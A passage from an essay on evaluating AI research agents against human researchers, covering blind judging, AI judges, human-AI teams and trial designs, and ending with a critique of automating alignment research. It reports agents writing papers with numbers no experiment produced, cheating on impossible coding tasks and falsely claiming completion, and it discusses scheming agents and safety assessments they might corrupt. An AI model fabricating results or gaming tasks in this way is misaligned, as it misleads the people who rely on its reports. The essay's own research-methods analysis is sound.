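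The judges' familiarity with the questions may also have affected their grades. In a side comment, the persona judge wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", but an agent can miss that point and still answer the question well in another way.

### Keeping both expertise and blinding

The original authors can spot faults that an ordinary reviewer would miss. The TabPFN judge knew which earlier papers the agent had repeated and knew from experience that its signals don't work. But the authors can't be blind, because they recognise their own paper. Outside experts could judge the authors' paper and the agent's side by side, with the authors supplying knowledge but no grades:

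1. Before the agent starts, the authors hand over their finished paper. They also write a briefing for the judges on the closest earlier work, suitable datasets and common mistakes, without describing their own method.
2. An editor outside both teams puts the two papers into one template with one length limit and removes names and links.
3. Experts from the same subfield who haven't seen the authors' paper read both in random order. They grade each paper and say which is better.
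4. Some pairs contain two human papers or two agent papers, so judges can't assume that there is one of each.
5. The judges guess who wrote each paper after submitting their grades.
6. The authors then list factual errors in the agent's paper, and another specialist does the same for theirs. Judges may revise their grades, and the investigators report both versions.

Reading the papers side by side cancels out differences in how lenient judges are, but it also makes differences in style easier to notice. Zhong and colleagues instead never showed a reviewer both a proposal and the human paper it matched. That probably gives reviewers fewer clues about whether an AI or a human did the work, but it needs more reviews for the same precision. A pilot could measure how well judges can identify the source under each design.

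The design doesn't give both sides equal time, since the authors may have spent months on work that the agent has six days to do. It also favours the humans unless investigators include some abandoned projects, written up by the teams that dropped them.

### What a manuscript can hide

A judge who reads only the paper has to trust that the experiments took place as described. Zhang and colleagues had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, grade their 117 agent papers from the manuscripts alone. They also had three AI agents review each paper with access to its code, logs and results.

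| Mean score out of 10 | Manuscript only | With code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. When the code and results were also available, all three agents' scores fell, and Codex nearly caught up with Claude Code.

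Zhang and colleagues then inspected every paper themselves. They found that 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's contradicted the underlying files, for instance by reporting numbers that no experiment had produced. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

Access to the files may not fully explain the lower scores, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. A cleaner test would give the same reviewers some papers with the files and some without. The human papers' scores might also have fallen if anyone had reviewed their code.

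Access to code makes blinding harder, because comments, file names and timestamps can reveal an agent. Investigators can instead give the code to auditors who know the source of each paper. The auditors use the same checklist for human and agent papers, checking whether every reported number matches the logs, whether the code does what the paper describes and whether the references exist. The blind judges then receive each manuscript with a short list of discrepancies in standard wording.

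### AI systems as judges

Researchers who need hundreds of reviews will be tempted to use AI judges. In the 2024 ideas study, Si and colleagues tested how well several of them could separate ideas that human reviewers ranked in the top quarter from those ranked in the bottom quarter. The best AI judge matched the human ranking 53.3% of the time. Human reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. These models are old, but the experiment shows why agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of an AI judge when the reviewers barely agree with one another.

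Consistency isn't enough either, because an AI judge may give a paper nearly the same grade every time while relying on something irrelevant, such as polish. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human judges later named, but listed them among minor complaints. The AI reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so this doesn't show that they could recognise a good one.

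Zhang and colleagues found that the Stanford tool gave accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, while human reviewers gave them 1.52 points more. The comparison overstates the human advantage because the human scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. But the tool would also have accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected.

AI judges are more useful for narrow questions. In *IdeaTaste*, a model decided whether two documents shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 70% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the question. Checking numbers against logs is also a narrow task, and people can verify what the judge finds.

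If investigators want AI grades for overall quality, they can use blind human grades to correct them. Suppose an AI judge grades 100 papers from each arm and puts agents 0.6 points ahead. Human judges then grade a random 20 of those papers from each arm. On these 40 papers, the human judges put agents 0.1 points ahead, while the AI judge puts them 0.5 ahead. The AI judge therefore favours agents by about 0.4 points, and subtracting this from its overall result gives a corrected lead of 0.2. The uncertainty in that correction depends on the 40 papers with human grades, so more AI grades can't remove it.

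## Agents alone, humans alone and the two together

Most of the studies described so far compare agents with people. Many researchers will work with agents, though, so a full comparison includes a third arm in which people and agents work together. Comparing each pair of arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Agents alone against humans alone | Could agents replace researchers on these problems? |
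| Humans with agents against humans alone | Does access to agents help researchers? |
| Humans with agents against agents alone | Does the researcher still add anything? |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they also do better than the AI alone. A laboratory that must keep a person in charge, for legal or safety reasons, mainly needs to know about augmentation. A laboratory that is free to use people, AI or both needs to know about synergy, because without it either people or AI alone would do at least as well as the two together.

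### Why a strong AI may not make a strong pair

Suppose an AI and a researcher each answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an experiment supports its hypothesis. The AI is right 90% of the time and the researcher 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The researcher forms an opinion, sees the AI's answer and then decides.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% |
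| Only the AI right | 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% |
| Only the researcher right | 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% |

The researcher and the AI both answer 67.5% of the questions correctly and disagree on 30%. If the researcher follows the AI in half of these disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, the pair scores 67.5 + 15 = 82.5%. The AI has improved the researcher's score, but the laboratory would have done better to use the AI alone.

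The pair's answers differ from the AI's only when the researcher overrules it. Each correct overruling gains a right answer and each mistaken one loses a right answer, so the pair beats 90% only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. A researcher who overrules at random is correct in just a quarter of them, because the AI is right in three out of four disagreements. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the researcher keeps a right answer when he or she has one, and w the share in which the researcher keeps a wrong one. The pair beats the AI if

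0.075r > 0.225w, or r > 3w.

The researcher therefore has to be more than three times as likely to hold on to a right answer as to a wrong one.

| Right answers kept (r) | Wrong answers kept (w) | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 87.0% |
| 60% | 20% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 93.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

In the second row, the researcher has some ability to tell when the AI is wrong, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

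Under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right, and over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong. When the researcher follows the AI half the time, the pair loses 11.25 points to under-reliance and 3.75 to over-reliance.

A better AI makes the researcher's task harder. With independent errors, the required ratio of r to w is the AI's odds of being right divided by the researcher's, here 9/3 = 3. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the ratio would be 33. Shared errors also raise the ratio. If both were wrong on 7% of the questions instead of 2.5%, it would be 6, and the pair would reach only 93% even if the researcher judged every disagreement correctly.

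### Experiments with doctors and other users

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline sets it slightly too high.

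The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. One research team in the meta-analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

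Combinations also did worse than the better of the human or AI alone in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by an average of 0.19, which could be chance. Research involves both kinds of task, and the AI systems in these experiments are old, so the averages are a poor guide to what researchers would gain from agents today.

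In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why people fail to benefit from AI assistance. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five specialists. The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistically ideal combination of the two would have reached 0.88.

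The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that there was no disease and did harm when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving it too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose disease and health are equally likely at first, and the radiologist and the AI both notice a shadow that makes disease four times as likely as health. The probability of disease is then 80%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A researcher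 and an agent could make the same mistake if both relied on the same flawed benchmark.

A later experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. Investigators can use the agent-only and human-only arms to estimate the value of dividing research problems this way. In the earlier example, agents and humans both averaged 0.55 when half of the problems had a clear metric. Giving those problems to agents, which scored 0.9 on them, and the open-ended ones to humans, who scored 0.5, raises the average to 0.70. Investigators have to choose the rule for dividing the problems before seeing the results or test it on new problems, since a rule chosen to fit the results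 would seem to work better than it does.

Language models have produced similar gaps. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and graders didn't know which group each answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

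As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Nobody tested why the physicians gained so little, but one possible reason is that the investigators refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. Comparing GPT-4 alone with physicians using GPT-4 therefore mixes the effect of the physician with the effect of the prompt. In a study of research, people in the assisted arm should get the same instructions and tools developed for the agents working alone.

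A similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient instead of on diagnosis. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer per case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

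The third comparison is especially important for less skilled users because they often gain the most from AI assistance. In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024) had junior doctors look for collapsed lungs and other problems in 563 chest X-rays. The table gives the area under the curve for collapsed lungs, based on the combined scores of three doctors in each group.

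| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three doctors from other specialties | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Three radiology trainees | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| AI alone | | 0.971 |

The doctors from other specialties improved a lot with the AI, but only to almost exactly the level of the AI alone. The trainees may have done better with the AI than it did alone, though their own improvement from using it was not statistically significant. The table probably overstates the performance of the AI and everyone who used it, because the three senior radiologists who set the reference standard had seen the AI's output.

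### METR's trials with software developers

Software development is closer to research than reading scans is, and METR has run two randomised trials of it. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) describes the first. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI or had to work without coding agents, chatbots or AI autocompletion.

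Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Screen recordings suggested that they lost time explaining solutions they often already knew to the AI, checking and repairing its output, and continuing to use it on tasks where it didn't help. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the developers' mistaken impressions still show that self-reports can be unreliable.

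METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and the true benefit probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI:

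- Some refused to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to this.
- Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

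A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose AI saves 80% of the time on 20 tasks and 10% on 80 others, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. If developers leave out the 20 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task. Another option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the reason to hold back particular tasks, but developers who don't want to work without AI may decline to take part. It also needs more participants, because differences in skill between developers no longer cancel out.

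Self-reports avoid these recruitment problems but are much harder to trust. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that Anthropic engineers put their own productivity gain at 50% in a survey of 132 people in late 2025. By July 2026, METR cited self-reported gains of about twofold from its own work and about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation of a model called Mythos Preview. Both sources advise great caution. Current agents may well have made people several times faster at some tasks, but the 2025 trial showed that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. People may also base their estimates on tasks they would never have attempted without AI. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now chose different kinds of task.

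### A randomised study of researchers with an agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised study of one part of research, reproducing published results from a paper's code and data. Five of the study's authors worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted ten, five of them with an agent built on GPT-5.4, making 50 sessions of up to three hours.

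Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the time limit and no session with it did.

The third question is whether the human added anything. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, a person started the agent and it then did all the work, so the study was in effect comparing an agent alone with a human alone. In the other six, people clarified the task, corrected mistakes or approved a new approach, and the agent might have failed without them. A separate arm of agents working alone would have shown how often agents fail without such help.

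The speed-up is good evidence that the agent helped these five people, although they were testing a claim in their own paper and knew which condition they were in. Nadgir and colleagues also had no independently verified results to check the reproductions against, so the study measured speed but not correctness. However, session length includes time when the agent worked unattended, so the agent may have cut the researchers' own working time by much more than a factor of two.

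### What "human alone" means when everyone uses AI

Banning AI from the human arm used to make the comparison cleaner, but by late 2026 it also makes the arm unrealistic. Researchers who have written code with an AI assistant for two years may be slower without it than they were before they started using one. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But if researchers can use any AI they like, the human arm becomes an AI-assisted arm, and its results will partly depend on how good the AI is.

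*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds for AI capabilities refer to human performance without specifying whether the humans may use AI. Investigators can choose from at least three kinds of human arm.

| Human arm | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | What people can do by themselves | People have lost practice, and some will refuse or cheat |
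| Ordinary AI tools | What a laboratory gets from its staff today | The tools improve every few months |
| The agent under test | Assisted performance | People need time to learn to use it |

A laboratory deciding whether to replace its researchers' work with that of agents needs the second arm, in which researchers use tools, because that is how the work is done now. The investigators have to list the permitted tools with their exact versions, keep them fixed, and limit their claim to "researchers with these tools". If the tools include a chatbot built on the same model as the agent, the agent and the researchers may make many of the same errors, and a small gap between them doesn't show that people without AI would do as well.

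A ban on AI tools makes more sense when the question is what humans can do on their own. Investigators can limit the ban to the part of the work they want to compare, as TasteVal did by letting a coding agent run the experiments its experts designed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* allowed ordinary web searches in the sessions without the agent but banned AI-written search summaries, which people might use without noticing.

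Hidden AI use in the unaided arm shrinks the measured benefit. Suppose an agent raises scores by 10 points, but 30% of the people in the unaided arm secretly use it and 20% of those in the assisted arm don't. The share of users then differs by 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, and the measured benefit is only 5 points. Dividing 5 by 0.5 recovers the 10 points, as long as the agent helps everyone equally, assignment to an arm doesn't otherwise affect people's work, and the investigators know who used the agent. Dropping the people who broke the rules is a worse solution, because those who secretly turn to AI may be the ones who were stuck.

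Hidden AI use also affects the comparison with agents working alone. If AI helps the people who cheat, the supposedly unaided humans score too high and the agents look worse than they are.

### Order, training and records

When each researcher works both with and without the agent, on different problems, differences in skill cancel out. In the earlier example, human attempts had a variance of 0.36, of which 0.16 came from lasting skill. Suppose there are 24 problems, each with one aided and one unaided attempt, and the agent's benefit has a variance of 0.25 across problems. The standard error of the average benefit is 0.201 with 48 researchers who make one attempt each, and 0.165 with 24 researchers who make one attempt in each condition.

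The drawback is that the first condition may affect the second. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 258 scans without AI and then again with it two weeks later. Their median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, but the session with AI always came second, as in the Singapore mammogram study, so practice may explain part of the fall. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists also became faster as they got used to the software, although their accuracy did not change.

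Besides having half of the researchers start with the agent, investigators can compare only the first condition each person worked in, since nothing came before it. Agarwal and colleagues did this and got similar results. This check is less precise because it uses half the data, but a large difference from the full results would suggest carry-over.

People also need time to learn when an agent is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. People working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when they got feedback, and slightly worse when they didn't.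 The difference between the conditions with and without feedback was 0.34 standard deviations (interval −0.01 to 0.69). None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

Longer use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to better judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using AI in their normal work. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it.

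In research, feedback on a real problem often comes too late for participants to learn from it. Before the study, investigators can give participants practice problems with known answers, including some the agent gets wrong, and show them the answers afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example cases with the AI's output, but the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight. Investigators should therefore test whether the training worked and report results by order of attempt, so readers can see whether people were still improving when the study ended.

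Investigators need good records to check compliance and explain the result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave the physicians study accounts and saved their conversations with GPT-4, which showed that everyone whose transcript survived had used it. To detect or prevent private use in the unaided arm, investigators need screen recordings or computers that block other AI services. They should also separately record how long the researcher was actively working, how long the agent was running and how much time passed overall. If a researcher starts an agent, spends four hours on something else and then takes an hour to check its output, the task has used one hour of human time over five hours.

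To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, investigators also need to know what the researcher would have done without the agent. At a few important decisions, such as whether to abandon a method, they can ask the researcher to write down a choice before seeing the agent's advice, then record the advice and the final decision. Suppose a later check shows the agent was right in 30 of 40 disagreements. If the researchers overruled it correctly six times and wrongly six times, they added nothing on balance. They also left four of the agent's ten errors uncorrected, so better training could still make the pair better than the agent alone. Writing down a choice first may make people more attached to it, so investigators should ask only some participants to do this and check whether their results differ from the others'.

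## From a study result to real research

A comparison measures how people and agents perform in a study, but a laboratory deciding who should do its research needs to know how they would perform on its own projects, where mistakes have consequences.

### The laboratory effect

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had read in the clinic. The radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. They may have been more careful when a patient's health depended on the answer, but they also had detection software in the clinic and not in the laboratory, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*.

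Soh and colleagues retested ten expert readers and found the opposite: scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic. Five of the readers had the women's earlier mammograms, as in the clinic, and five did not, but the median score rose in both groups. The rise may be partly an artefact, because Soh and colleagues designed each reader's set to include ten cancers the reader had caught and ten he or she had missed. With so many past misses, a second reading would probably look better by chance alone. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists also missed fewer cancers in the laboratory, where cancer was much more common. Laboratory scores can therefore be higher or lower than clinical ones.

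Test results describe groups better than individuals. For readers in the study by Soh and colleagues who had access to the earlier mammograms, agreement between test and clinical performance was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as high as the 0.77 between two identical test sessions. But Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of 27 US radiologists in which the correlation between test and clinical performance was only 0.41 for specificity and not detectable for sensitivity.

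A program that reads images gives the same output for a given image in the laboratory and the clinic, so the laboratory effect changes only the human results. Suppose researchers average 5.0 in a study but would average 5.5 on their own projects, while agents average 5.2 in both. The study would put agents 0.2 ahead, although they would be 0.3 behind on real projects. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the error could be larger or smaller.

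A laboratory could measure part of this effect by listing problems whose answers it could use, committing to act on the results for a random half, and telling participants which half. If people do better on that half, their scores on the other half understate what they can do.

### From old mammograms to a randomised trial

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) tested a Google system on mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The system's false-positive rate was lower than the original readers' by 5.7 percentage points in the US data and 1.2 in the UK data. The readers made their decisions in real practice, so the laboratory effect didn't distort them. But no radiologist had seen the system's output, so the comparison couldn't show how radiologists would respond to it.

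A later British project, AIMS, tested Google's technology in three further ways. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two, and *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) summarises all three.

The first was a larger retrospective comparison, with 115,973 women and 39 months of follow-up. That was long enough for cancers that only the AI had flagged to appear. The AI caught a quarter of the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round.

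In the second, the system read 9,266 new cases at 12 screening sites as they came in. According to the ISRCTN registration of *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS) Part C*, this "silent" run was designed to keep the AI's output from influencing patient care. The run revealed that current mammograms differed from the historical ones used in training, which a test on old data alone could not have shown. The team monitored how often the system flagged women and adjusted its threshold.

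The third was a reader study in which the AI replaced the second of two readers for 45,602 women, and pairs of people settled the disputed cases. This arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers and would have needed 46% fewer human readings, but the pairs wrongly overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged. The AI had been more sensitive than the first human reader in the retrospective comparison, and some of that advantage was lost when people made the final decisions.

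Only a trial can show what happens to patients when clinicians act on the AI's output. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious regions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the earlier analyses.

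| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44%. The ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had set the non-inferiority margin at 20%, so the upper limit of 1.18 was just within it.

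In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so despite its size, it doesn't show how much women benefit from finding more cancers.

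MASAI also doesn't complete the evidence for Google's system, because it tested a different product, Transpara 1.7. A British trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the final result appeared in January 2026. By then, Transpara had a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Research agents change much faster, so a trial of similar length would report on models that were no longer in use.

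### The same stages for research agents

| Stage | In breast screening | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | The AI reads old mammograms | Agents attempt problems from finished projects |
| Silent | The AI reads new mammograms, but nobody acts on its output | Agents work on the same question as a current human project, and nobody on the project sees their results |
| Randomised | Chance decides how each woman's mammogram is read | Chance decides who carries out each new project |

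Most of the comparisons described so far use finished projects or specially built tasks. They can show that an agent solves a problem somebody has already defined. But an agent given a finished project may propose an experiment the original team never ran, and investigators then have to run it to find out whether the idea was good.

A silent run would also include badly posed questions, missing data and changes of plan. The shadow evaluations came close, but the human papers they used were already finished. *Into the Unknown* used new questions, but no human team worked on them. In a silent run, the investigators would seal the agents' results until the human project ended, then have judges compare them with the human team's results.

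Randomly assigning live projects to agents or human researchers would show what happens when other people rely on the results. METR's developer trials came closest to this design because they randomly assigned real tasks, but they compared software developers working with and without AI, not agents working alone. The production trial in the weak-to-strong study tested a method the agents had found and did not randomly assign projects.

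In a randomised trial of research, the counterpart of an interval cancer would be a serious error that passes review and comes to light later. Such errors may be too rare for a laboratory to compare. If 5% of projects in each arm contained one, the trial would need about 300 projects per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the agents' rate is at most 5 percentage points higher than the humans'. If investigators followed only 30 agent projects and found no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be nearly 10%.

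### The argument for handing over alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a plan for automating alignment research, inspired by proposals from Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Agents would first do empirical work, such as coding and running experiments. They would then help to show that each new generation of agents is safe, and would take over primary responsibility once they outperform humans at all the relevant tasks. The argument for this last step can be laid out as follows:

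1. The agents aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Researchers can identify the tasks that make up alignment research and measure how well agents and humans do each one.
3. Agents do better than humans on all of them.
4. If every task is done better, the conclusions that depend on those tasks are more reliable too.
5. Each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so the current agents can do the work needed to make the next one safe.

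Therefore, agents can take over the research and prepare the evidence about their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute grant that the agents aren't scheming. They argue the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming.

They first object to the claim that researchers can measure performance on all the relevant tasks. Some tasks have no clear criteria, and people's judgments of them are systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much more capable model in use. Agents trained on human approval may learn to produce answers that look right to people, and a study with human judges may then count those answers as successes.

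The other objection is that good individual results don't guarantee a good overall assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but rest on the same unrecognised assumption. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% at first, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance, even after all ten results, that the shared assumption is false and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

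0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Ten more papers with the same assumption would reduce the first estimate to about one in a million but leave the second at 5%.

Agents can do better on average and still produce more wrong assessments. Suppose an assessment rests on five papers and is wrong if at least three contain a serious error. An error is "shared" if it affects all five papers.

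| | Chance that a given paper is wrong | Part due to shared errors | Chance that the assessment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | none | 0.9% |
| Agents | 5% | all | 5.0% |
| Humans | 10% | a quarter | 2.9% |
| Agents | 5% | half | 2.5% |

In the first two rows, agents make half as many errors per paper as humans but produce wrong assessments almost six times as often. In the last two rows, humans also share some errors, and the agents' assessments are slightly more reliable.

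Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more strongly correlated than people's because agents share weights, training data and training methods. They also give four reasons why the errors could be harder to find:

- Training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.
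- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
- Future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but in alignment research, a laboratory could release a dangerous model based on a wrong assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that human researchers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and often train in the same few groups. Human reviewers also missed most planted errors in the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Unless agents are worse in these respects, the objection doesn't count against handing research over to them. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect agents to be worse, but they don't measure whether they are.

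Another reply is that laboratories could start by giving agents checkable work, where failures can be measured, and learn how they fail while people stay in charge of the overall assessment. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. They agree that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present.

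This is a good reason to automate gradually, but not to hand over all research. An agent that does well on checkable work may not do as well on work that is hard to check. Even seemingly checkable work involves judgment. For instance, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

Agents could also help people check research, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider this promising but say existing methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are correlated.

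Delaying the use of agents in alignment research also carries risk. If AI systems become more capable faster than human researchers can study them, the delay could leave more dangers undiscovered. How much risk to accept from using agents depends partly on how often they make serious errors that nobody catches, and how often different agents make the same ones.

### Planting known flaws

Investigators can estimate both by planting flaws, because they know which flaws reviewers should find. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. In a head-to-head comparison, people and agents could separately review the same collection. The collection should also include sound papers so that investigators can count false alarms.

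Planted flaws can also show how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose they check 40 papers from each side, with the following results.

| | Human papers | Agent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 30% | 10% |
| Real serious errors found | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated real errors in total | 6/0.3 = 20 | 3/0.1 = 30 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 14 | 27 |

The agents' papers seem to have half as many errors but probably have more. This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If agents' real errors are harder to find, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, the estimate of 30 is too low. Investigators can make the planted flaws more realistic by copying errors that each side has made, especially ones that earlier reviewers missed.

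To measure correlation, investigators can have several people and several runs of the agent review the same flawed papers, then count how often two reviewers miss the same flaw. In a hypothetical example, a person misses 40% of flaws and an agent misses 30%.

| Two reviewers | Flaws both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20% | 16% |
| Two agents | 24% | 9% |
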